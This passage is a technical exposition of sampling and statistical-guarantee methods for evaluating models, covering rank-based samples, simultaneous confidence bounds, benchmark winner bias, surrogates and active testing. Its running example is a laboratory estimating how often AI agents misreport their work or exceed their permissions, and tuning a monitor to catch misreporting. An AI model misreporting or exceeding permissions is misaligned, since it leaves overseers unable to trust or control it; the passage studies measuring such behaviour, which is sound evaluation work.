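When the values are distinct, no design with the same guarantees can be much smaller. When the threshold equals the value of the item ranked $i$, that item makes up $1/i$ of the total. By the earlier argument about segments of a single item, its inclusion probability must then be at least $k/(k+i)$. Adding this up over the 10,000 ranks gives about 461 items, compared with 560 for the sample by rank. The logarithmic growth is therefore unavoidable if users can choose any threshold and any segment after the sample is drawn.

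Repeated values make the sample smaller. An item with value $v$ then needs an inclusion probability of only $k/N(v)$, where $N(v)$ is the number of items with a value of $v$ or more. Each distinct value adds at most $k$ items in expectation, so the expected total is at most $k$ times the number of distinct values. If a three-grade scale has 9,000 harmless transcripts, 900 minor cases and 100 severe ones, the expected size for $k=100$ is $90+90+100=280$. On a ten-point scale the limit of $10k$ is 1,000, but the expected size still never exceeds the 560 for distinct values. If each step up that scale halves the number of transcripts that reach it, the expected size is about 428.

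### Drawing the sample in one pass

An evaluator with a sorted list can include the $i$-th item independently with probability $\min\{1,k/i\}$. To fix the number of items for each threshold, the evaluator can instead go through the items from the highest value to the lowest, give each a random number between 0 and 1, and keep only the $k$ smallest numbers so far. The first $k$ items enter the sample automatically. A later item enters if its number is below the largest of the $k$ kept numbers, and its number then replaces that one.

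Here is a run with $k=2$ and made-up random numbers:

| Value | Random number | Two smallest so far | Enters? | Inclusion probability |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 220 | 0.62 | – | yes | 1 |
| 100 | 0.35 | – | yes | 1 |
| 23 | 0.81 | 0.35, 0.62 | no | |
| 19 | 0.47 | 0.35, 0.62 | yes | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.35, 0.47 | yes | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.28, 0.35 | no | |

The probability in the last column is the cutoff for the item's random number. It is also the item's chance of entering the sample, given the earlier random numbers, so dividing by it keeps the estimate unbiased. The estimated number of items with a value of at least 10 is $1+1+1/0.62\approx3.6$, compared with a true number of 4. The estimated sum of all the values is about 366, compared with a true sum of 372.

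The item ranked $i$ enters if its random number is among the $k$ smallest of the $i$ numbers seen so far, which happens with probability $\min\{1,k/i\}$, so the expected sample size is the same as before. *All-Distances Sketches, Revisited* (Cohen, 2013) analyses this scan for large networks, where a program visits the nodes in order of their distance from a starting point and keeps many near ones and few far ones. Ordering a bank by value poses the same problem. For distinct values and totals over the whole bank, Cohen bounds the relative error at $1/\sqrt{2k-1}$, or about 7% for $k=100$. Items of equal value must share one probability, and the program may have to remember the random numbers of a few unsampled items to compute it.

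The scan can also merge samples. If the laboratory draws a sample from each month's transcripts, it can run the scan again on the sampled transcripts alone and get the sample for the whole year. This works because a transcript is left out of its monthly sample only when $k$ transcripts with higher values have smaller random numbers, and those same $k$ would also keep it out of the yearly sample.

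*Adaptive Threshold Sampling* (2017) states that multi-objective samples built from the smallest random numbers generally have no unbiased estimate of the variance, because one item's random number can affect whether another is sampled. In the scan with distinct values, an item's random number can affect only whether lower items are sampled, so the sum of $f(w_i)^2(1-p_i)/p_i^2$ over the sampled items, where $p_i$ is the probability in the table, is an unbiased estimate of the variance.

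All this assumes that each item's value is final when the scan reaches it. The value may still be changing if it is the number of warnings a user has triggered across billions of log lines, too many to tabulate by user. Cohen, Geri and Pagh (2020), in *Composable Sketches for Functions of Frequencies*, explain that thresholds are then among the functions for which no small summary suffices in the worst case. They replaced the universal sample with easier ones, such as a sample drawn in proportion to value, and measured overheads from 93 to 773 on real data. A sorted table of a million items has an overhead of about 14.

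They also find that the problem is much easier when values follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, so that the item ranked $i$ has a value roughly proportional to $1/i$. Sampling in proportion to value then gives probabilities proportional to $1/i$, the pattern needed to serve every threshold. An ordinary sample for estimating the sum therefore works for every threshold if it is made $H_n$ times larger.

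### Capped sums

Some users only want totals that limit how much any single item can count, such as the money spent without authorisation with each transcript capped at 1,000 dollars. An item with value $w$ then scores $\min\{t,w\}$, where $t$ is the cap. Adding these scores for different caps, with non-negative weights, gives functions that rise more and more slowly as $w$ grows, such as $\log(1+w)$, but cannot give $w^2$ or a threshold function.

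An item's share of the capped total is largest when the cap equals the item's own value, so its base probability is

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j\min\{w_i,w_j\}}.$$

If the values of $m$ items all lie between $a$ and $e\,a$, each item's ratio has a numerator of at most $e\,a$ and a denominator of at least $m\,a$. Each ratio is therefore at most $e/m$, and the group adds at most $e$ to the overhead, whatever $m$ is. About $\ln(w_{\max}/w_{\min})$ such groups cover the whole range. Cohen bounds the sample size by $e\,k\ln(w_{\max}/w_{\min})$, which doesn't depend on $n$.

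Thresholds are more demanding than caps because a threshold between two nearly equal values gives one item 1 and the other 0, whereas every cap gives them nearly equal scores. For values from 1 to 10 and $k=100$, the bound is 626, more than the 560 items that cover every threshold in a bank of 10,000. But the bound is loose. If the values are spread evenly between 1 and 10, the base probabilities give an expected sample size of only about 130, whether there are 10,000 values or a million.

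### Distances and clusters

A similar saving is possible when the items are points with distances between them, such as prompts with a measure of how much any two differ. Each query point $z$ defines a rule that scores an item by its distance from $z$, and there may be infinitely many query points. A plain random sample can miss the few distant items that make up most of the total distance.

Chechik, Cohen and Kaplan (2015), in *Average Distance Queries through Weighted Samples in Graphs and Metric Spaces*, show that the overhead for all query points together is at most 36, whatever the size of the bank or the dimension of the space. Their construction needs distances from only one well-placed item $u$, meaning one whose median distance to the others is at most twice the smallest such median. At least half the items qualify. Each item $i$ then gets the base probability

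$$\max\left\{\frac1n,\;\frac{d(u,i)}{\sum_j d(u,j)}\right\},$$

and these add up to at most 2. Items fairly close to $z$ make up only a small share of its total, so $1/n$ is enough for them up to a constant. For an item far from $z$, the triangle inequality makes the distance from $u$ at least half the distance from $z$, so the second term is enough up to a constant.

The relative error is at most $\sqrt{18/k}$, so an error of 10% needs $k=1{,}800$ and a sample of up to 3,600 items. That can be more than a third of a bank of 10,000 items, but it is a tiny fraction of a bank of a billion. Chechik and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants.

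Clustering costs are harder. A user picks $c$ centres, and each item's score is its distance, or squared distance, to the nearest one. *Clustering Small Samples with Quality Guarantees* (Cohen, Chechik and Kaplan, 2017) proves that the overhead for all sets of $c$ centres is at most $8c+2$ for distances and $32c+4$ for squared distances. The method starts from one good clustering and bases each item's sampling probability on its share of that clustering's cost and on one over the size of its cluster. The second quantity keeps every cluster represented in the sample, which matters if a user places no centre near one of them.

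The overhead must grow with $c$. If the data form $c+1$ tight clusters far apart, any choice of $c$ centres leaves at least one cluster without a nearby centre. When it leaves out just one, that cluster accounts for almost the whole cost, so the sample needs about $k$ items from it. The user might leave out any of the clusters, so the sample needs about $k$ items from each, an overhead of about $c+1$.

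These guarantees hold for each set of centres separately. For accuracy $\varepsilon$ on all sets at once, *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means* (2024) gives a sample size of about $(c/\varepsilon^2)\min\{\sqrt c,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ for squared distances in ordinary space, ignoring logarithmic factors. The size falls to about $c/\varepsilon^2$ for data that cluster well. Worst-case sizes can also be far larger than necessary. Cohen and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits with a target error of 20%, enlarging the sample only when a check failed. They needed less than 4% of the images, while the worst-case bounds they compared against required all of them.

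### Metrics that don't follow the order

The universal sample works for functions of the single number used to order the bank. It also works for a band of values, but less accurately. For example, transcripts rated from 4 to 6 are a subset of those rated 4 or higher, so the error depends on what share of that larger group they make up.

The estimate for a rule unrelated to the order can be poor, as it was for misreporting when the laboratory read every flagged transcript. If misreporting is also unrelated to spending, the 560 transcripts sampled by rank estimate its 5% rate with a relative error of about 31%, compared with 18% for a plain random sample of the same size. Using the maximum rule and giving every transcript at least a 4% chance of selection limits the error to 22% and keeps the guarantees for all the thresholds, but raises the expected sample size to about 720.

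The guarantee also applies only to the order used for sorting. If the laboratory sorts transcripts by a program's guesses of their severity, the guarantee covers every threshold on the guesses, but it may not cover thresholds on the reader's ratings, which can follow a different order. A severe transcript that the program placed near the bottom has an inclusion probability of only about 1%.

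## Accuracy for each metric and accuracy for all metrics at once

The error bounds for multi-objective samples apply to one metric at a time. Suppose the laboratory reports fifty metrics, and each estimate has a 95% chance of falling within its stated margin. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty do is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

Cohen distinguishes two guarantees, which she calls ForEach and ForAll. For a family $F$ of scoring rules, the *per-score guarantee* (ForEach) limits

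$$\max_{g\in F}\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\hat T_g}{T_g}-1\right)^2\right],$$

and the *simultaneous guarantee* (ForAll) limits

$$\mathbb E\left[\;\max_{g\in F}\left(\frac{\hat T_g}{T_g}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Accuracy for each metric is measured by the largest of the expected squared errors, and accuracy for all metrics at once by the expected value of the largest squared error. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it can be much larger. For example, if the estimates of ten metrics are each off by 100% in a different tenth of all possible samples and exact in the rest, the first quantity is 0.1 but the second is 1, because in every sample one of the estimates is off by 100%.

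The guarantee that a report with fifty metrics needs depends on how people will use it. A customer who only ever wanted the rate of misreporting needs the per-score guarantee. But most readers look for the highest rates, and a company may release a model only if every rate is below a limit. Both uses need the simultaneous guarantee. If fifty harmful behaviours each have a true rate of 5%, and the estimates come from 400 transcripts with independent errors, the highest estimate will be about 7.5% on average. A reader might conclude that this behaviour is the model's main weakness, when its estimate is highest only because of noise.

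### The union bound

Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ items independently from the population, and every score lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average for one metric is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the *union bound*, and statisticians call its use for this purpose the Bonferroni correction. With $m$ metrics, the chance that any of them is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\beta$ gives

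$$n=\frac{\ln(2m/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 3 percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, the sizes are:

| Metrics | Items needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,050 |
| 50 | 4,220 |
| 100 | 4,610 |
| 10,000 | 7,170 |

Each doubling of the number of metrics adds about 385 items to the required sample. With 400 items, going from one metric to fifty widens the margin from 6.8 to 9.7 points. Sample sizes based on Hoeffding's inequality are conservative because the inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation requires at most about 1,070 items for one metric and 3,370 for a hundred.

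A margin of 3 percentage points is useless for a behaviour that occurs 1 time in 1,000. *Optimal Approximations Made Easy* (Csikós and Mustafa, 2020) gives a bound for relative error. A plain random sample of $\frac{3}{r\delta^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\beta}$ items is enough to estimate every rate above a floor $r$ to within a fraction $\delta$ of its true value, and lower rates to within $\delta r$. For a hundred metrics and $\delta=0.5$, this is about 1,990 items with a floor of 5% and about 100,000 with a floor of 0.1%.

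Multi-objective samples have no such floor. For each metric's total over the bank, the chance of an error above a fraction $\delta$ is at most $2e^{-k\delta^2/3}$, so the same argument gives $k=3\ln(2m/\beta)/\delta^2$. Keeping errors within 10% requires a $k$ of about 1,110 for one metric and 2,280 for fifty, before multiplying by the overhead. According to Cohen, increasing $k$ by a factor of order $\log|F|$ always suffices.

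The union bound only works for a list of metrics that the evaluator fixes before seeing the scores. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies this to tests of how much a model leaks about its training data, where the tester would like to use whichever threshold gives the best result. The tester has to fix a finite grid of thresholds first, then correct for every threshold in the grid, not just the chosen one.

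*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lets a model answer only some questions, to keep the error rate below a limit in every subject. Dropping the correction raised the rate of violations from 0.6% to 14% with 57 subjects, but did no harm with a hierarchy of five groups. The 14% isn't strong evidence about practical systems, because the model was answering fewer than 2% of the questions.

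### Metrics that overlap

The union bound adds up the chances of failure as if no two metrics ever failed together. If two metrics are nearly the same, they mostly fail in the same samples, and the sum counts those samples twice. If all fifty metrics are identical, the evaluator needs only the sample size required for one metric.

Combined metrics can also be accurate without a separate guarantee. If the estimates of five totals are all within 10%, the estimate of any harm index that adds them with non-negative weights is also within 10%, because its relative error is a weighted average of the five errors. Cohen therefore counts only the rules from which the others can be built. For all nondecreasing functions of one number, she needs a factor of only about $\log\log n$, since the number of items above a threshold changes by a large factor only about $\log n$ times.

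For other overlapping metrics, an evaluator can estimate the correlations from the data. In the method from *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), a program simulates 100,000 sets of normally distributed errors with the estimated correlations and records the largest error in each set, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces 1.96 in every interval.

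Using the correlations may reduce the required sample size only slightly. *Measured or Real?* (2026) computes 210 simultaneous intervals for differences between models on the ARC benchmark. The multiplier is 3.675 under the union bound and 3.513 with a method that uses the correlations. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the multiplier, the union bound requires about 9% more items.

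Using correlations also carries a risk when there are few items. In simulations with pass-or-fail scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that intervals of this kind, with a nominal joint coverage of 95%, all contained their true values in 78% of runs with 15 items, 88% with 30 and 95% with 100. The union-bound intervals did so in at least 97% of runs at all three sizes. An evaluator with few items would do better to use the wider union-bound intervals.

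The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator scores many models on one test, since each model has its own list of item scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, studied 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 test images of the benchmark ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had erred independently. The plain union bound guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. A bound that takes the agreement into account covers about four times as many models. The plain bound could cover that many with about 10% more images, because the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

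### Infinite families

For an infinite family, $\ln(2m/\beta)$ is infinite. But on a finite set of items, 0-or-1 rules can produce only finitely many patterns of scores, often far fewer than all possible patterns. A family *shatters* a set of items if its rules produce every pattern of zeros and ones on that set. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

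Thresholds on one number have dimension 1. No threshold gives 1 to the lower of two items and 0 to the higher one, so the family can't shatter any pair. Bands, such as severity from 4 to 6, have dimension 2. As *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling* (2011) explains, no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.

A family of dimension $d$ produces at most $(et/d)^d$ patterns on $t\ge d$ items, so the logarithm of the number of patterns grows only like $d\ln t$. Csikós and Mustafa use this to explain why the sample size need not depend on the number of rules or the size of the bank. Draw a first sample large enough for the union bound over all patterns on the bank. The first sample is much smaller than the bank, so it has far fewer patterns, and a smaller second sample drawn from it suffices. The sizes fall quickly as one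 repeats this, while the errors add up slowly. In *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (2017), the resulting size for a margin of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The theorem leaves the constant open, so a laboratory can't use it to work out how many transcripts to read. The exact constant is known for thresholds. By Massart's version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the chance that any threshold is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single metric. So 2,050 items are enough for every threshold at once.

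Another approach is to choose a set of representative rules such that every rule in the family is close to one of them. The size of the smallest such set is called the *covering number*. The evaluator applies the union bound to the representatives and adds an allowance for the differences between them and the other rules. *Chaining* repeats this with finer and finer sets. The finer sets are larger, but the differences they measure are smaller and easier to estimate.

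Some families are too rich for a small sample to estimate all their metrics accurately at once. For example, the family with one rule for every half of the bank shatters any set of $n/2$ items, so its VC dimension is $n/2$. But its overhead is only 2, as in the earlier example with 20 items, so the per-score guarantee needs about $2/\varepsilon^2$ items. For a relative error of 10%, that is about 200 items from a bank of 10,000.

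One such sample leaves out 9,800 items. Any 5,000 of these form a half with an estimated total of 0 and a true total of 5,000. A half that contains all 200 sampled items has an estimate of 10,000, twice the true value. Every sample has such halves, even though any half chosen before sampling would probably have had a good estimate. The sample must contain more than $n/2$ items to keep the estimate for every half above zero, and at least two-thirds of the bank to bring every estimate within 50% of the true value.

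A single demanding group of this kind does not have to make the whole sample large. Suppose a bank of a million items has 100 equal groups. The evaluator wants to estimate the total for every possible half of one group, but only the overall total for each of the other 99, to within 50%. Scaling up all the maximum-rule probabilities until the demanding group's probability is two-thirds raises the other groups' to one-third, for a sample of about 337,000 items. Setting the probabilities group by group requires about 6,700 items from the demanding group and 100 from each of the others, or under 17,000 in total. Cohen uses an example of this form to show that the maximum rule, which is nearly optimal for per-score guarantees on every segment, can be far from optimal for simultaneous guarantees.

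### Picking the best of several models

Picking the model with the highest score biases that score upward, even if each model's score is unbiased on its own and nobody has adapted anything to the test. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 50%, and each is tested on 400 items, which gives each score a standard error of 2.5 points. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the top model's measured score will be nearly 54% on average.

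If the models are tested on the same 400 items and agree on 85% of them, their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The expected overstatement then falls to about 2.1 points, because the error that all the models share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias on 14 language-model benchmarks. The top score was an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, and more than one point too high on seven of the benchmarks. The largest overstatement was on a benchmark with 50 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks and had 173 entries. Its two leaders tied at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

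Their method draws many samples of tasks from the benchmark (268 tasks each for SWE-bench Verified), ranks the models again on each sample, and measures how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger number of tasks. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because otherwise chance gaps in the original scores would look like real differences between models, and the method could misjudge the bias.

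To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on a random half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error of the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that it can overshoot when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. The bias is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. The correction doesn't cover the further bias that can arise when developers adapt models to earlier results.

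### Optimising over a sample

An evaluator who only needs to choose a good candidate doesn't need accurate estimates for all of them. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 possible settings for a monitor, each of which flags a different set of 300 transcripts, and wants the setting that catches the most misreporting. Cohen uses the term *ForOpt* for the guarantee that the best candidate on the sample is nearly the best on the whole bank.

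Let $g^*$ be the truly best setting and $\hat g$ the one with the highest estimate on the sample. Although $g^*$ is unknown, it doesn't depend on the sample, so the per-score guarantee applies to it, and its estimate is probably at least $(1-\varepsilon)T_{g^*}$. The estimate for $\hat g$ is at least as high. So if $\hat g$ is a poor choice, its estimate must be too high.

The evaluator can test for that. The choice of $\hat g$ doesn't depend on a fresh validation sample, which only has to estimate this one total. If the test confirms that $T_{\hat g}\ge(1-\varepsilon)\hat T_{\hat g}$, then

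$$T_{\hat g}\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat T_{\hat g}\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat T_{g^*}\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)^2\,T_{g^*}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10\%$, the chosen setting catches at least 81% as much as the best one. If the test fails, the evaluator doubles $k$, picks the best setting on the larger sample and tests again. Each item keeps its random number, so the larger sample includes the earlier one and the laboratory can reuse all its readings. Even a failed test bounds the true optimum between the validated total of $\hat g$ and roughly $1+\varepsilon$ times the inflated estimate for $\hat g$.

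Cohen starts this algorithm at $k=1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 100 here. That is optimistic, because the estimate for $g^*$ could then easily be more than 10% too low without the test detecting it. Starting at about 600 keeps the chance of this below 5%. The union bound over all 1,000 settings would require starting at about 3,180.

Cohen and colleagues used this method when they clustered the handwritten digits. Clustering minimises a cost, so the danger is choosing a clustering whose cost the sample greatly underestimates. On two million artificial points, the algorithm stopped at a sample of about 5%, and the estimated cost of the chosen clustering was off by about 0.2%, well within the 10% target. The sooner the test passes, the smaller the sample can be. If the family of candidates were as rich as all the halves of a bank, some candidate would keep looking far better than it is, and the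 sample would keep doubling until it contained much of the bank.

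## Choosing items before their scores are known

Every design so far sets an item's inclusion probability from its score, but an evaluator learns the score only by running the model or judging its output. The evaluator therefore has to use a *surrogate*, an easily obtained prediction of an item's score made before the score is known. A surrogate can come from a keyword search, a small model that skims each transcript, or a record of the items that earlier models failed.

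A bad surrogate makes the estimate less accurate, sometimes less accurate than plain random sampling. It doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every item with a non-zero score has a positive chance of selection.

### What a surrogate's mistakes cost

Suppose one surrogate flags 200 of the laboratory's 10,000 transcripts for metric A, which counts transcripts where the agent exceeded its permissions. Another flags a different 200 for metric B, which counts transcripts with misreporting. A third score, a rating of how clearly the agent explained its work, is about the same for every transcript. With $k=100$, metrics A and B each require a probability of 100/200 for their own flagged transcripts, and the third requires 100/10,000 for every transcript. Under the maximum rule, the 400 flagged transcripts get a probability of 0.5 and the other 9,600 get 0.01. Readers then judge about $200+96=296$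 transcripts.

If A's failures are exactly its 200 flagged transcripts, the relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{200\times\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}}}{200}\approx7\%,$$

compared with about 40% for a uniform sample of 296.

Now suppose there are 20 more failures, which the surrogate missed, among the transcripts with a 0.01 probability of being read. Each of them adds 99 to the variance, while each flagged failure adds 1. The relative error rises to $\sqrt{200+1{,}980}/220$, or about 21%. If the laboratory had given the unflagged transcripts a probability of zero, its estimate would have averaged 200 instead of 220, however many flagged transcripts it read.

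The problem is usually not visible in the sample. In about 82% of draws, the sample contains none of the 20, so the estimate is near 200 and its apparent error is still 7%. In most of the other draws it contains one, which counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate to about 300. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the sampled scores, contains the true total only about 75% of the time.

A *floor*, a minimum inclusion probability for every item, limits the error. For a rule that scores 0 or 1, the variance is at most $T/\pi_{\min}$, where $T$ is the true total and $\pi_{\min}$ is the floor, so the relative error is at most $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}T}$. Here the third metric supplies a floor of 0.01. Even if all 220 failures were among the unflagged transcripts, the relative error would be at most 67%. But a uniform sample of the same size would have an error of 39%, so in that case the laboratory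 would have done better without that surrogate.

Raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.02 requires 96 more readings and lowers the error with 20 missed failures from 21% to 16%. The laboratory can instead keep the expected number of readings at 296 and move some from the flagged transcripts to the rest, using probabilities of about 0.29 for the flagged transcripts and 0.019 for the others. The error for A then falls to 18%, but the error for B, if its surrogate made no mistakes, rises from 7% to 11%.

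The best balance depends on how much the evaluator trusts the predictions. If an item's score $g_i$ is uncertain, its expected contribution to the variance is $\mathbb E[g_i^2](1/\pi_i-1)$. For a fixed expected sample size, the sum of these terms is smallest when

$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\sqrt{\mathbb E[g_i^2]},$$

unless a probability reaches 1. For a 0-or-1 score, this is the square root of the predicted chance of failure. If a surrogate predicts a 90% chance for one transcript and 0.1% for another, the first should be 30 times as likely to enter the sample, not 900 times. Sampling in proportion to the score itself is best only when the predictions are certain.

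### Drawing items one at a time

An evaluator who scores items one by one can improve the surrogate along the way. After 50 transcripts, readers may have found a kind of failure that the surrogate doesn't account for, and the evaluator can look for more of it. But the inverse-probability estimate uses each item's overall inclusion probability, which now depends on what readers would have found in transcripts they never opened, so nobody can calculate it. The evaluator does know the probability of each draw when making it.

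Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, built an evaluation method on those probabilities. Let $N$ be the size of the bank and $M$ the number of items to label. At step $m$, the evaluator draws item $i_m$ from the remaining items with probability $q(i_m)$, which may depend on everything learned so far. If $L(i_m)$ is the item's *loss*, a score for how wrong the model's answer is, the estimated average loss is

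$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,L(i_m),\qquad v_m=\frac{(N-M)\,r_m+(M-m)}{N-m}.$$

At step $m$, $N-m+1$ items remain, and $r_m$ is the item's probability under a uniform draw, $1/(N-m+1)$, divided by its actual probability, $q(i_m)$. If the draw is uniform, $r_m$ and the weight are both 1. With $N=10{,}000$ and $M=300$, a first item drawn with half the uniform probability has a weight of about 2, and one drawn with twice the uniform probability has a weight of about one half. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced this estimator and proved it unbiased. An item's weight depends on how likely it was to be drawn, but the average weight is the same at every step.

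Kossen and colleagues predict each item's loss with a second model and draw items with probability proportional to the predicted loss. They also set a minimum probability for every item in case the second model is badly wrong. By the calculation above, drawing items in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss would give a lower variance when the predictions are uncertain.

In tests on image classifiers, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy on two of the easier image collections, and about half as many on a harder one. But for a classifier trained on only 250 images, using the classifier's own uncertainty as the surrogate was worse than uniform sampling. That surrogate makes the same predictions as the classifier, so it can't identify the classifier's confident mistakes. A random forest, a simpler kind of model that makes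 different mistakes, was the best surrogate in that test.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made the method practical for language models by reducing the computation it needs. Their surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and then stays fixed, so it needs no retraining after each label. It can also be much smaller than the model under test. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The median reduction in estimation error compared with uniform sampling was 32% across data sets, models and budgets of up to 400 labels.

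One failure resembles the laboratory's 20 missed transcripts. Using a large surrogate to choose film reviews worked poorly when the tested model was also large. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were labelled incorrectly. When both models confidently agree on the right answer for such a review, the method gives it a low probability of being sampled, but the incorrect label gives it a high loss. If it is sampled, it has a large effect on the estimate. The problem disappeared when Berrada and colleagues removed the reviews with high losses. An evaluator who is still collecting labels can't do this in advance, and if the labels were correct, it would remove real failures.

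They also tried an older method that uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels, but it did worse in most of their comparisons. Unlike a surrogate that only chooses items, one that supplies scores can bias the estimate.

### Groups of items with equal chances

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that these weights did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks where models write out their answers. One reason is that uncertainty about the next word includes uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But a surrogate signal based on meaning did not help either. The researchers blame the weights, which become very large when a question is easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

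Their alternative goes back to a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The evaluator divides the bank into groups, called *strata*, and draws a fixed number of items at random from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ items whose scores have a standard deviation of $S_h$, and the evaluator samples $n_h$ of them, the variance of the estimated total is

$$\sum_h\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}-\sum_hN_hS_h^2.$$

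Only the first sum depends on the allocation. For a fixed total sample, it is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_hS_h$, which is called *Neyman allocation*. This assigns more items to strata that are large or have varied scores, and very few to a stratum where nearly every item has the same score.

Fixing the number of transcripts drawn from each stratum also removes the error caused by random sample sizes. If metric A's failures are exactly its 200 flagged transcripts, reading any 100 of them gives an estimate of exactly 200 failures, so the relative error falls from 7% to zero. When the 20 failures missed by the flag are included, the error falls only from 21% to 20%, because nearly all of it comes from the unflagged stratum.

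The standard deviations are unknown before scoring, so Liu and colleagues estimate them with a smaller model. It answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata of equal size. The stand-in for each stratum's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}+0.75$, where $p$ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never above 0.5, so apart from rounding, no question is more than five-thirds as likely to enter the sample as any other. This limits the harm from the smaller model's mistakes, but it also limits how much the allocation can help.

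The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, with an average saving of 22.9%. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same accuracy as 30 with uniform sampling. Small differences between allocations mean little in these experiments. In one test with 100 labels, the method's squared error was 80.7% of that of uniform sampling, compared with 85.7% for an allocation based on the true standard deviations. That allocation should be the best possible, so the gap must come from rounding or from noise in the simulation. The experiments cover only questions whose answers a program can check, so they provide little evidence about judging long transcripts.

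### Learning from earlier models

When developers test many models on the same questions, past results can serve as the surrogate. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with a method called Factorized Active Querying. The method describes each model's abilities with a short list of numbers, and the abilities each question requires with a list of the same length. It uses the two lists to predict the chance that the model answers correctly. It sets each question's list from past results. A new model's list starts at the average for earlier models, and the method updates it after every answer.

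Let $z_j$ be 1 if the new model answers question $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_j$ be the current prediction. The method draws question $I_t$ with probability $q_t(I_t)$ at step $t$, and after $n$ draws from $N$ questions it estimates the accuracy as

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the predicted accuracy, and the second corrects it with a real answer. Averaged over the possible draws, the correction equals the true accuracy minus the predicted one, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are wrong.

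Only the differences between answers and predictions add to the variance, so the method should draw questions more often when their outcomes are hard to predict. If $p_j$ is the true chance of a correct answer to question $j$, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. Early in the test, the method also favours questions whose answers would be most informative about the new model's abilities. By default, it reserves 5% of the probability for uniform sampling, so no correction can be more than 20 times as large as it would be under uniform sampling.

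Wu and colleagues used results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions. They treated the older half of the models as history and tested the method on the newer half. With a complete history, the method was as accurate as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On one benchmark, 1,500 draws were as accurate as a uniform sample of about 7,500. The researchers also compared the method with the strongest of several simpler ones, which they chose after seeing the results to give the simpler methods an advantage. Even the strongest would have needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions.

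How much the method saves depends heavily on the past results available. With only 0.1% of them, it had a modest advantage over the simpler methods, except at the two largest budgets, where it had none. On a benchmark with no past results, it used information from another benchmark and matched uniform sampling with at most 1.32 times as many draws. A laboratory testing for a behaviour that no earlier model has shown would be closer to this case.

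The 95% intervals rely on a normal approximation that improves as the number of draws grows. In the experiments, they contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. A simple bound that holds for any number of draws gives a margin of 157 percentage points after 1,200 draws, which is uninformative because accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%.

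### From one metric to several

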